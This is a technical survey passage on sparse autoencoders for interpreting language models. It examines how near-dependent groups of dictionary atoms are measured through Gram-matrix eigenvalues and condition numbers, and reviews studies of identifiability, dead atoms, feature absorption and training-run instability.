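
R(S) = ((λ_1 − 1)² + … + (λ_n − 1)²) / n.

There is no need to compute the eigenvalues, because the sums behind the Welch bound give

R(S) = (sum of the squared off-diagonal cosines) / n.

A random estimate takes even less computation. If g is a vector of n independent standard normal numbers, the squared length of G_S g, divided by n, is R(S) + 1 on average. One draw per input is enough, so Nelson and colleagues can add the score to the training loss, weighted by 0.1, with almost no extra computation.

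Nelson and colleagues build S from one input at a time. Combining the supports of two random inputs would usually reveal little, because when the supports span orthogonal subspaces, the score of their union is just the average of their separate scores. For each input, they take the encoder's coefficients before the sparsifying step and keep the 2k with the largest absolute values. The first k are the input's support, and the other k are the atoms that narrowly missed it. The atoms that missed tend to overlap with the active ones, so an encoder is most likely to confuse the two groups. For the input a_1 + a_2 in example A, a_3 has an inner product of 1.41 with the input and would normally be in S even if the final code leaves it out.

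However, the runners-up may never form the support of any input, so the measured score is a stress test, not an estimate of the approximate RIP. The test is probably harsher than one on an average union of two supports, but it can still miss the worst union.

### What good conditioning would guarantee

Nelson and colleagues prove two theorems about stability. The first is the impossibility result for four atoms in one plane, where every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that uses different atoms. In their proof, the rest of the dictionary lies in the same k-dimensional subspace as those four atoms. For the SAEs they trained, this would put 4,096 atoms in 40 of the 768 dimensions, which is very unlikely in a trained dictionary.

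The second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs trained on the same data must have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. Both must satisfy the approximate RIP with δ below 1. Each atom must be the only one that some pair of observed supports has in common. The codes on each support must vary in all k directions, and the reconstruction error must never exceed a small ε. The proof has four steps:

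1. Good conditioning keeps the subspaces of different supports apart.
2. Take k varied inputs that share one support in the first SAE and one support in the second. Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs to within ε, so the two subspaces nearly coincide.
3. Take two supports in the first SAE that share only the atom a_i. The matching supports in the second SAE also share exactly one atom, which must be close to a_i or −a_i.
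4. With the atoms matched, similar reconstructions imply similar codes, again because of the conditioning.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalized the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. This exposed a gap in step 2. The original assumption supplied varied inputs that shared a support in the first SAE, but not necessarily in the second. They replaced that assumption with a stronger one about how the codes spread out. The Lean proof covers the explicit error bounds but not the derivation of the varied inputs from the new assumption, which is only on paper.

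How small does ε have to be? The theorem requires

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k (α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²),

and ζ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of k varied codes. For activations of length 1, ζ can't be much above 1 in a well-conditioned dictionary. With k = 40 and perfect conditioning (δ = 0), the error therefore has to stay below about 0.007. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M have a typical error of about 0.4, some 60 times too large. Even their best SAE on artificial data has an error of about 0.03. The theorem gives a reason to expect that better conditioning helps, but it doesn't guarantee stability for any SAE in the paper.

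### What the penalty changed

The experiments compare four kinds of SAE, all with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. The first is the usual TopK. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so it allows negative ones. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds the penalty on the score to AbsTopK. iSAE-ME also replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines its code in five steps.

Nelson and colleagues trained each kind with different random seeds and matched the atoms of the resulting dictionaries. They then measured how well the supports agree, as the number of atoms in both supports divided by the number in either. To separate the dictionary from the encoder, they also recomputed every code with OMP, which they call an oracle. The results for Pythia-160M and for DINOv2, an image model, were:

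| | Squared error | Score | Agreement, own encoder | Agreement, OMP | Cosine of matched atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Pythia, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| Pythia, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Pythia, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
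| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| DINOv2, iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2, iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

Comparing AbsTopK with iSAE shows what the penalty does. On Pythia, the score fell from 0.183 to 0.114 and agreement under OMP rose from 0.398 to 0.472, or from roughly 23 to 26 shared atoms out of 40. But agreement under the SAE's own encoder fell from 0.631 to 0.526, or from about 31 shared atoms to 28. On DINOv2, agreement under the SAE's own encoder rose from 0.524 to 0.585, while agreement under OMP barely changed. The penalty reliably improves the score, but users see only the codes from the SAE's own encoder, and those became more stable only on DINOv2. The table gives no spread between runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

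The largest gain on Pythia came from allowing negative coefficients, which raised agreement from 0.398 to 0.631 without changing the score. A likely reason is that AbsTopK doesn't need pairs of near-opposite atoms.

The name "oracle" also overstates OMP's accuracy, since OMP can pick wrong atoms when the dictionary is coherent. On both models, OMP gave less agreement than the SAE's own encoder in every row. Nelson and colleagues infer that a dictionary's stability is partly separate from its conditioning, since a solver should do at least as well as the encoder on a dictionary that is well conditioned everywhere.

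On Pythia, the penalty barely changed how well single atoms detect known concepts (0.906 without it, 0.907 with it). It made interventions on one concept more selective, raising the selectivity score from 0.031 to 0.043, but plain TopK also scored 0.043.

Artificial data show more clearly why minimizing the score can be a mistake. In one test, the true atoms came from a mixture of clusters, so many overlapped. The penalty lowered the score from 0.229 to 0.095 and raised the encoder's agreement from 0.393 to 0.497. But iSAE-ME did much better with a score of 0.230, reaching an agreement of 0.873 and a squared error of 0.040 instead of 0.319. If the true atoms overlap, an accurate dictionary should have a high score, and a penalty that pushes the atoms apart will make it less accurate.

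### What an averaged score can hide

The score should be compared with a random baseline. The average squared cosine between random directions is 1/d, so a set of n random atoms has an expected score of (n − 1)/d, which is 0.103 for 80 atoms in 768 dimensions. Nelson and colleagues' other artificial dataset used random true atoms, and all four SAEs scored between 0.098 and 0.106 on it, even though they differed greatly in quality. The matched atoms of two TopK runs had an average cosine of 0.606, compared with 0.999 for iSAE-ME. On Pythia, the penalty removed about 86% of the excess over the random baseline.

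A score near the baseline doesn't rule out dependent groups. If some combination of the 80 atoms is exactly zero, one eigenvalue is 0 instead of 1, which adds 1/80 = 0.0125 to the score. The other 79 eigenvalues must rise slightly to keep the sum at 80, but this adds only another 0.0002. A set of 80 atoms can therefore be exactly dependent and still have a score of 0.0127, about an eighth of the value for random atoms.

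The score can rise only a little when a set contains exact dependences. With the mixtures from the earlier example, the four atoms in the impossibility theorem have eigenvalues 0, 0, 1.2 and 2.8, so they contain two exact dependences. Placing them among 76 random atoms would raise the expected score from 0.103 to about 0.17, which is still below the 0.183 that Nelson and colleagues measured for an ordinary TopK SAE.

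Squaring the cosines also discards their signs, so examples B and B' both score 0.23, just as they have the same Babel values.

We can still get a guarantee from a very low score. If the smallest eigenvalue is λ_n, the others must share the missing 1 − λ_n, and working out the least possible score gives

λ_n ≥ 1 − √((n − 1) R(S)).

For 80 atoms, the right-hand side is positive only if the score is below 0.0127. The Welch argument shows that randomly chosen groups of 80 from a dictionary with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions have an average score of at least 0.084. Supports that occur in the data could have lower scores than random groups, but the measured values are still far above 0.0127.

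The published figures also average over inputs. If one input in a hundred involved an exactly dependent group, the dependence might add as little as 0.00013 to the mean score. Averaging over eigenvalues and then over inputs gives a reasonable training signal because the result is smooth and takes little compute. To find near-dependent groups, it would be better to compute the smallest eigenvalue for each of the same sets of 2k atoms and look at the lowest values. Each 80 × 80 matrix takes a few million multiplications, so a laptop could process 10,000 inputs in seconds to minutes. The random baseline is 0.46, and the eigenvector for any value far below it shows which atoms to examine.

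### Conditioning and dead atoms

Poor conditioning may also affect which atoms survive training. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that it is one reason why so many atoms die. They treat an SAE encoder as a one-step approximation to the lasso. The lasso solution can change sharply with the input, and they give the scale of this sensitivity as

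(largest singular value of D_inactive^T D_active) / (smallest eigenvalue of D_active^T D_active).

The denominator concerns dependence among the active atoms, and the numerator concerns their overlap with the inactive ones. Chaudhry and colleagues treat these as separate conditions in their later work on Hoffman constants. According to the starvation argument, a single linear layer can't follow the solution when the sensitivity is high. Training then pushes the troublesome atoms below the activation threshold, where they no longer receive a gradient.

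Their remedy is the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), which minimizes

½|x − b − Dz|² + λ (w_1 z_1 + … + w_m z_m) + β (z_1² + … + z_m²).

The last term, a ridge penalty, adds 2β to every eigenvalue of the active Gram matrix in the encoding problem, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least 2β however dependent the atoms are. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that the ideal code then changes by at most 1/(2√(2β)) times the change in the input.

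The ridge penalty resolves the ambiguity in a fixed way but leaves its source, the dictionary, unchanged. For the input a_1 + a_2 in example A, a ridge penalty alone with β = 0.05 gives coefficients of about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.64. This code is stable, but it uses all three atoms for an input built from two.

With a weak ridge penalty, the guarantee hardly matters. For Llama 3.1 8B, Chaudhry and colleagues set β to 0.0001, which gives a floor of 0.0002 and a factor of 35. Example A has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.005 and a factor of 14 without a ridge penalty, so by this measure it would not need one. However, the reported squared errors are per coordinate. If the training loss also averages over the 4,096 coordinates, the same β acts 4,096 times as strongly and the floor is about 0.8.

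The weights w_i adapt during training according to each atom's average activation relative to that of the most active 5% of atoms. The formula gives frequently active atoms a smaller penalty, but Chaudhry and colleagues attribute AEN-SAEs' greater use of the dictionary to a larger penalty on those atoms. The reason for the improvement is therefore unclear.

They also prove that, under idealized conditions, the method identifies the atoms that are ever active on the data. If a_1, a_2 and a_3 are all useful somewhere in the data, the theorem doesn't help to choose between a_3 and the other two for a given activation.

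### Condition numbers of active sets

Chaudhry and colleagues list the smallest eigenvalue and the condition number of the active Gram matrix among their metrics, but they report only three condition numbers. On artificial data with a coherence of 0.9, the condition number was about 21 for AEN-SAE and 769 for an SAE with a ridge penalty but no adaptive weights. On Pythia-70M, the median for the SAE without adaptive weights was above 10^13.

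These figures depend on which atoms count as active. The paper defines the active set over a batch of inputs and gives its size as a few hundred atoms at most, which is plausible for one input but not for a batch. The Pythia-70M batches contained 8,192 tokens with 32 active atoms each, or 262,144 activations spread over 4,096 atoms, most of which were alive. If the set includes every atom that fires in the batch, it almost certainly has more than 512 members, and more than 512 atoms in 512 dimensions are always linearly dependent. The smallest eigenvalue would then be zero whatever the geometry, and the condition number would reflect only rounding or the small constant that the formula substitutes for zero. A median above 10^13 is consistent with this explanation. The Llama batches, with 4,096 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, probably have the same problem.

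The artificial data had 1,024 true atoms in 256 dimensions, and each input used 16 of them. Each atom mixed its own random direction with one direction shared by all atoms, so every pair had a cosine of about 0.9. Condition numbers of 21 and 769 can't come from more than 256 atoms, so these active sets must have been smaller than one would expect from a full batch.

Yet a condition number of 21 is suspiciously low. Sixteen atoms with pairwise cosines of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 14.5 and 0.1, so their condition number is 145. Even three such atoms have a condition number of 28. An SAE that had learned the true atoms and used them would therefore have a condition number well above 21. AEN-SAE may instead have learned one atom for the common direction and separate atoms for the individual ones. Such a dictionary would be well conditioned and would need 17 active atoms instead of 16. It might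 describe the data better, but the condition number would be low because AEN-SAE had replaced the coherent atoms instead of recovering them.

On the same data, with 16 active atoms per input, TopK left 97.7% of its atoms dead and AEN-SAE left 40.9%. Explained variance was 0.470 for TopK and 0.507 for AEN-SAE. With 32 active atoms, the gap was wider, with explained variance of 0.547 for TopK and 0.665 for AEN-SAE.

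### Coherence in the presence of dead atoms

For the language models, Chaudhry and colleagues rely mainly on nearest-neighbour coherence, the largest absolute cosine between an atom and any other. They report its maximum and its 90th percentile over the dictionary. A selection of their results:

| | Active atoms | Dead atoms | Explained variance | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
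| Pythia-70M, TopK | 16 | 2.3% | 0.680 | 0.326 | 0.986 |
| Pythia-70M, AEN-SAE | 18.2 | 6.6% | 0.632 | 0.685 | 0.936 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 32 | 13.9% | 0.760 | 0.329 | 0.989 |
| Pythia-70M, AEN-SAE | 33.9 | 1.3% | 0.719 | 0.628 | 0.963 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TopK | 32 | 88.0% | 0.505 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AEN-SAE | 34.5 | 55.4% | 0.199 | 0.143 | 0.585 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TopK | 127.8 | 80.3% | 0.656 | 0.438 | 1.000 |
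| Llama 3.1 8B, AEN-SAE | 125.8 | 39.3% | 0.469 | 0.218 | 0.989 |

AEN-SAE has a lower maximum in every comparison. Its 90th percentile is higher than TopK's on Pythia and lower on Llama, and the paper's tables mark both differences as improvements. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret TopK's low percentile on Pythia as a sign that it neglects groups of correlated features, and its higher percentile on Llama as redundancy. Each interpretation could be right, but the percentile can't be evidence for either if higher counts as better on one model and lower on the other. The paper also has an error in its Pythia results, where AEN-SAE's percentile at about 32 active atoms is 0.516 in the text and 0.628 in the table.

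Dead atoms make the percentiles hard to compare, because many of them probably remain close to their random starting points. For random atoms, the 90th percentile would be about 0.19 in a dictionary the size of Pythia's and 0.08 in one the size of Llama's. At 32 active atoms on Llama, only 12% of TopK's atoms are alive. If the live atoms are the more coherent ones, the top 10% of the dictionary includes most of them. AEN-SAE has 45% of its atoms alive, so the top 10% covers less than a quarter of them. Computing the percentiles over live atoms only would solve this.

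The count of dead atoms also put TopK at a disadvantage, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained it without the auxiliary loss that TopK SAEs normally use to revive dead atoms. They left it out to compare the methods without such aids. AEN-SAE's better utilization came with a large loss in explained variance, which was 20% at about 32 active atoms on Llama, compared with 51% for TopK. Nearest-neighbour coherence only compares pairs, so neither table shows whether groups of three or more atoms became less dependent.

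### Weighting cosines by how atoms fire

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* keeps the pairwise cosine but weights it by how the two atoms are active together. The effective interference between atoms i and j is

I_ij = cos(a_i, a_j) × (average of z_i z_j over all inputs).

The average of z_i z_j over all inputs equals the share of inputs on which both atoms fire times the average of z_i z_j on those inputs. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.7 and fire together on one input in 10,000, and another two have a cosine of 0.1 and fire together on one in 100. With coefficients of the same size, the second pair has about 14 times the effective interference of the first.

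This definition comes from expanding the squared length of the reconstruction. The average squared length is the sum of each atom's own contribution, which is the average of z_i² over inputs, plus I_ij for every ordered pair of different atoms. A positive I_ij means the two atoms' contributions reinforce each other, which the paper calls constructive, and a negative one means they partly cancel. The sign doesn't show whether the interaction helps or harms the reconstruction.

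The paper uses this measure to study how an SAE's design affects its atoms. The simplest design uses the atoms themselves as encoder weights and has no bias. The active coefficients are then z = D_S^T x. If they are also the least-squares coefficients, D_S^T (x − D_S z) must be zero, and combining the two equations gives

G_S z = z.

Every code on the support must therefore be an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. If the codes vary in all directions, all the eigenvalues must be 1, which makes the active atoms orthogonal. In B the eigenvalues are 0.04 and 1.24, so this SAE can never produce the least-squares coefficients when all five atoms are active. The same is true of the harmless B', so the design penalizes any overlap among active atoms, not just near-dependence.

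The paper proves that, for two active atoms in this design, a small gradient step reduces their squared cosine unless their contributions z_i a_i and z_j a_j are identical or their cosine is already zero. Training doesn't directly reduce the squared cosine of pairs that never fire together.

The main experiments used TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 atoms and k = 40 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size. During training, the total squared cosine over the whole dictionary rose, while the total squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Judged by geometry alone, the dictionary would have seemed to be getting worse, although the overlaps that the codes used were shrinking.

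The other designs allow active atoms to overlap. A learned bias can subtract the average disturbance that an atom receives from the others, and a learned gain can scale its response. In TopK SAEs, the trained biases and gains were close to the values the theory predicts. Separate encoder weights have the largest effect. With them, pairs of atoms that often fire strongly together tend to have positive decoder cosines, but each atom's encoder weights are nearly orthogonal to the other atom's direction, so the encoder can distinguish them. In TopK SAEs, moving from the simplest design to separate encoder weights lowered the unexplained variance from 11.8% to 8.3%.

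With separate encoder weights, the constructive and destructive terms together made up 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction, and their net effect was 15–25%. Interactions between active atoms therefore contribute substantially to these SAEs' reconstructions. The paper reports similar patterns in SAEs that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and on images of handwritten digits.

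A test based on the Gram matrix alone can't distinguish overlapping atoms that fire together on thousands of inputs from those that never do. It also can't show whether the encoder has learned to avoid activating overlapping atoms together.

But effective interference can also miss near-dependent groups. If an encoder sometimes substitutes a_3 for a_1 and a_2 in example A, but never uses a_3 together with either of them, every effective interference in the group is zero. The sets of 2k atoms that Nelson and colleagues use can catch this case because they include the runners-up. Effective interference is better at detecting cancellation. If the five atoms of B fire together with equal coefficients z, their individual contributions to the reconstruction's squared length add up to 5z², and the interactions subtract 4.8z², leaving 0.2z².

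Totals over the dictionary again provide little information about particular groups. In the experiments with repeated training, three random seeds produced similar curves for total interference but different dictionaries. Only 25% of JumpReLU atoms and 3% of Matryoshka atoms had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

Extending the measure from pairs to larger groups would need far more data. With 40 of 16,384 atoms active, the average pair fires together once in about 170,000 tokens, or 12 times in the 2 million tokens the paper used for evaluation. The average triple would fire together 0.03 times. Related atoms fire together much more often than average, so some larger groups can be counted, but for most groups of three or more the geometry is the only evidence.

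## What near-dependent groups in sparse autoencoders represent

A near-dependent group can reflect the structure of the model's activations or the way SAEs learn. Several atoms may together represent one multidimensional feature. Training may have picked one of many equally good sets of atoms for the same subspace. One atom may combine two concepts that have their own atoms, or two atoms may lie along the same line. We can work out how each cause affects the Gram matrix, but some causes look the same there.

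### Several atoms for one multi-dimensional feature

Some concepts seem to occupy a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around a circle. They also explain why an SAE would use many atoms for such a circle. Two atoms can span the plane, but most inputs would then need both. A sparsity penalty favours more atoms, each close to some of the inputs, so that one atom is often enough to represent an input.

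Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how fast the number of atoms must grow. Suppose a feature has p dimensions, its activations have length t, and their directions fill at least a small patch of the sphere. If an SAE spends at most k < p atoms on the feature and leaves an error of at most ε, it needs at least

C × (t/ε)^((p − k)/k)

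atoms, where C does not depend on ε. The proof compares areas. The activations within ε of a given k-dimensional subspace form a thin band, whose share of the sphere is roughly proportional to (ε/t)^(p − k). N atoms generate at most about N^k such subspaces, so N^k × (ε/t)^(p − k) has to exceed some constant. If k is at least p, an ordinary basis of p atoms is enough.

For a full circle with one positive coefficient per input, an error of 10% takes 32 atoms and an error of 1% takes 315. With 32 atoms, neighbouring atoms already have a cosine of 0.98. Michaud and colleagues found few atoms that close to a neighbour in Gemma Scope, and the live ones among them were atypical. So these SAEs probably rarely, if ever, cover circles this finely.

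Dalili and Mahdavi's second result is that a penalty on the total size of the coefficients can favor linearly dependent atoms. Take orthogonal atoms v_1 and v_2, a penalty of λ = 0.1, and an activation of length 1 halfway between them. The best code shrinks both coefficients from 0.707 to 0.607, for a loss of 0.131 (half the squared error plus the penalty). Adding an atom along the diagonal and using it alone lowers the loss to 0.095, even though this atom is an exact combination of the other two and adds nothing to the span. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any extra direction within the subspace lowers the average loss if the activations are spread evenly over the sphere. The result assumes optimal codes and does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

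The Gram matrix of n atoms that span p dimensions has n − p zero eigenvalues, so three or more atoms in a plane have a determinant of zero whatever their cosines. Seven atoms spread evenly around a circle, one per weekday, have pairwise cosines of 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, and their Gram matrix has two eigenvalues of 3.5 and five of zero. Circles found in practice need at least one more dimension. Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component usually measures intensity and the circle appears in the second and third. If a group spans only these three dimensions, at most three of its atoms can be independent.

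In the SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 atoms that respond selectively to month names. Twelve of them dominate different parts of the circle of months but account for only 28% of the 77 atoms' total activation on month names. Dalili and Mahdavi don't give the atoms' Gram eigenvalues.

In a broader measurement, Dalili and Mahdavi clustered atoms by cosine and counted the principal components needed for 80% of each cluster's variance. The median ratio of atoms to components was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. These ratios are weaker evidence of dependence than they look, because even independent atoms would have a ratio above 1. The count leaves out the last 20% of the variance, and principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean. If all the cosines in a cluster were equal, the ratio would be between 1.25 and 1.5. The excess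 over that range suggests shared structure, especially in GPT-2, but the discarded 20% is easily enough for every atom to have a direction of its own.

A test on artificial data partly fits the theorem. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs on sums of four features drawn from a set of 256, each with 1 to 16 dimensions. When they cut the number of active atoms from 64 to 32, or from an average of 16 per feature to 8, the number of atoms used for each 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647. The explained variance within those features fell from 93% to 47%, so the SAE also reconstructed them poorly. Features with 12 dimensions kept about 23 atoms, even though the average of 8 active atoms per feature is also below 12, probably because TopK can activate more atoms for one feature than for another. With 64 active atoms, most features received about two atoms per dimension. Non-negative coefficients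 would explain this, since each axis then needs one atom for each direction.

### Different training runs, different atoms

If a group of features fills a small subspace, many sets of atoms can describe that subspace about equally well, and which set an SAE learns can depend on its random initialization. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only the initialization. Each SAE had 16,384 atoms and k = 64. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if its cosine similarity with some atom in that run was at least 0.7. About half the atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%.

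In sets of equal size, the unstable atoms occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions compared with 80% to 81%. The subspace also recurs between runs. The leading directions of one run's unstable atoms captured another run's unstable atoms almost as well as the atoms they were computed from.

However, these sets are large, and any 769 atoms are dependent anyway. Suppose the unstable atoms were random directions in 451 dimensions, the lowest of these effective ranks. The Gram matrix of five of them would typically have a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.87, compared with about 0.90 in the full 768 dimensions. (The approximation (1 − √(n/d))² gives 0.80 and 0.85, slightly too low for so few atoms.) A low effective rank therefore gives little reason to expect small dependent groups. Three atoms whose Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of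 0.005 would be much stronger evidence that a particular code is ambiguous.

To test whether a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in general directions and 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness rule would lead us to expect this. Any three of the 20 are dependent, so the rule guarantees unique codes only for single features, and each activation contains an average of 1.6 features from the plane.

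If the threshold was again 0.7, a random direction in the plane would match a given feature 25% of the time, and at least one of 20 random directions would match it more than 99% of the time. So 20 atoms spread around the plane at different angles would not explain the low rate. The SAEs may have placed few atoms there, or atoms that point partly out of the plane.

In GPT-2, unstable atoms fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%), and their automatic descriptions mention substrings far more often (39% compared with 11%). When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, which suggests that the instability is not only due to the SAE seeing too few examples of these rare patterns. They caution that their results don't prove every unstable atom comes from a shared subspace.

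### Absorbed and mixed concepts

A third cause is that an atom for a specific concept fires in place of a more general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They describe a Gemma 2 2B SAE with an atom that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own atom. Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a concept divides into parts that are still easy to identify, such as separate atoms for words starting with "L" and with "l".

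Absorption results from sparsity. Chanin and colleagues showed this in a small artificial test with four orthogonal features. One feature, the child, occurred only when another, the parent, was also present. The SAE learned an atom for the parent that fired only when the child was absent, and an atom for the child that pointed along the sum of both features, so inputs with the child needed one active atom instead of two.

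To find the expected Gram matrix, let the parent p and the child c be orthogonal unit vectors, and let the mixture be m = αp + βc with α² + β² = 1. If the dictionary contains all three, the matrix is

```
          p    c    m
p         1    0    α
c         0    1    β
m         α    β    1
```

The triple's Gram matrix has determinant 1 − α² − β² = 0 and eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2. Example A is such a triple, except that its mixture also has a small component outside the span of the other two features.

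But an SAE that absorbs a strict child doesn't need a separate atom c, because the child never occurs without its parent. The dictionary then contains only p and m, and their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1 − α and 1 + α. If p and c contribute equally to m, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.29. The atom for "short" has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect words starting with S. If its cosine with the main atom for S is similar, the smallest eigenvalue of the pair is 0.88, which is too high to suggest near-dependence. The "short" atom still matters because it fires about five times as strongly as the main one. Setting it to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but this effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the classifier's direction from the atom.

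A near-dependent triple is more likely when both concepts also occur separately, as with French text, legal text and French law. Another possibility is a parent with many children. If n atoms each mix p with a different orthogonal child, using the same α and β, the variance inflation factor of p is

1 + nα²/β².

Ten children with equal shares give a factor of 11 and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.08, although each child's cosine with the parent is only 0.71 and the cosine between any two children is 0.5. With α = 0.12, even a hundred children would give a factor of only 2.5.

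Measurements from SAEs for Google's Gemini suggest modest overlap of this kind. Peng and colleagues selected 22 atoms that detect words starting with "a" or with two-letter prefixes such as "ac". The median cosine between them was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 atoms and 0.008 in one with 131,072. If every cosine were 0.144, an atom along the shared direction would have an inflation factor of 4.7. The larger SAE also had twice as many active atoms, so the lower median could come from either the larger dictionary or the increase in active atoms.

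An SAE can mix correlated concepts even without a strict hierarchy. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) used five orthogonal features, with two active on average, and made the first positively correlated with the other four. An SAE that started from the correct atoms but could use only 1.8 per input on average moved away from them, and the atoms for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component. The Gram matrix has the same eigenvalues in both cases, because flipping the sign of the first atom turns one matrix into the other.

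Mixing improves reconstruction when the SAE can't use enough atoms. In a larger test with 50 features, an SAE limited to five active atoms instead of the correct eleven had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error would therefore have meant rejecting the true one.

This mixing raises the cosines throughout the dictionary, so a high average can be a warning sign. For SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the average absolute cosine rose sharply below about 200 active atoms. Accuracy at detecting known concepts with a few atoms peaked near that number. The average had a clear minimum on Llama, but on layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range. They therefore recommend using the average to rule out settings that are clearly too sparse,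 rather than to find the best one. A raised average doesn't imply near-dependent groups, because small shared components leave the smallest eigenvalue of a small group close to 1.

Not every experiment produces the expected mixtures. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports no live atoms that met the criterion for a merged pair in any SAE trained on 256 artificial features, even when all the features belonged to nested pairs. But no run recovered all the true features, and the codes were about ten times as dense as they should have been, so the conditions that favour merging may never have arisen.

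### Near-duplicates and near-opposites

For two atoms with cosine c, the smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix is 1 − |c|. Its eigenvector gives the weights of the short combination, which have opposite signs for near-duplicates and the same sign for near-opposites.

Two nearly opposite atoms usually represent the two directions of one axis. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that a simple SAE with a weak sparsity penalty represents a single varying quantity with one atom if the quantity is active less than half the time, and with two opposite atoms if it is active more often. This fits the observation that such pairs occur among atoms that fire on many inputs and disappear when coefficients can be negative. Checking the encoder as well helps confirm a pair. The score in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* approaches 1 only if both the decoder directions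 and the encoder weights are nearly opposite.

A model can have opposite features even if the dictionary has no near-opposite pair. In the artificial data of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), two opposite features often shared one atom. One feature had a cosine of −0.9997 with its atom, but the atom never fired on it. Comparing directions by absolute cosine would have counted that feature as recovered.

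Opposite meanings don't have to lie on one axis, either. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports that removing or adding "plural" features could make Pythia-70M switch between singular and plural verbs. Using the corresponding "singular" features worked less well. The model seems to represent the plural directly and the singular as the absence of the plural.

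Near-duplicates can result from an SAE's design. Some SAEs divide their atoms among several "experts", only some of which process a given input, so different experts may learn the same atom. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reports that the share of atoms with a neighbour above a cosine similarity of 0.9 was high when one expert processed each input and much lower with two or more. Exact duplicates should be rarer in an ordinary SAE with a penalty on the coefficients. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a dictionary consists of a basis for one multi-dimensional feature plus duplicates, slightly rotating a duplicate lowers the average loss. Training would then tend to turn duplicates into neighbours that cover different parts of the same feature.

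Atoms with similar directions may still have different meanings. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of only 0.42 between the decoder cosines of atoms and the similarity of the atoms' written explanations.

### What the Gram matrix can decide

| Cause | In the Gram matrix | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| One feature with p dimensions | n − p eigenvalues near zero | Do the activations fill the subspace? |
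| Arbitrary choice of atoms | The same | Does retraining change the atoms but keep their span? |
| Two concepts and their mixture | One eigenvalue near zero | Does each concept also occur alone? |
| Absorption of a general concept | Often nothing unusual | Is the general atom silent where a classifier detects the concept? |
| Too few active atoms | Raised cosines in much of the dictionary | Do they fall when more atoms can be active? |
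| Near-duplicates | One eigenvalue near zero, weights of opposite sign | Do the atoms fire on different inputs? |
| Near-opposites | One eigenvalue near zero, weights of the same sign | Does one signed atom replace both? |

The explanations in the first two rows can both be true. The feature's dimension explains why the span is small, and the random initialization explains why these particular atoms span it. A single dictionary is enough to establish the first explanation but not the second.

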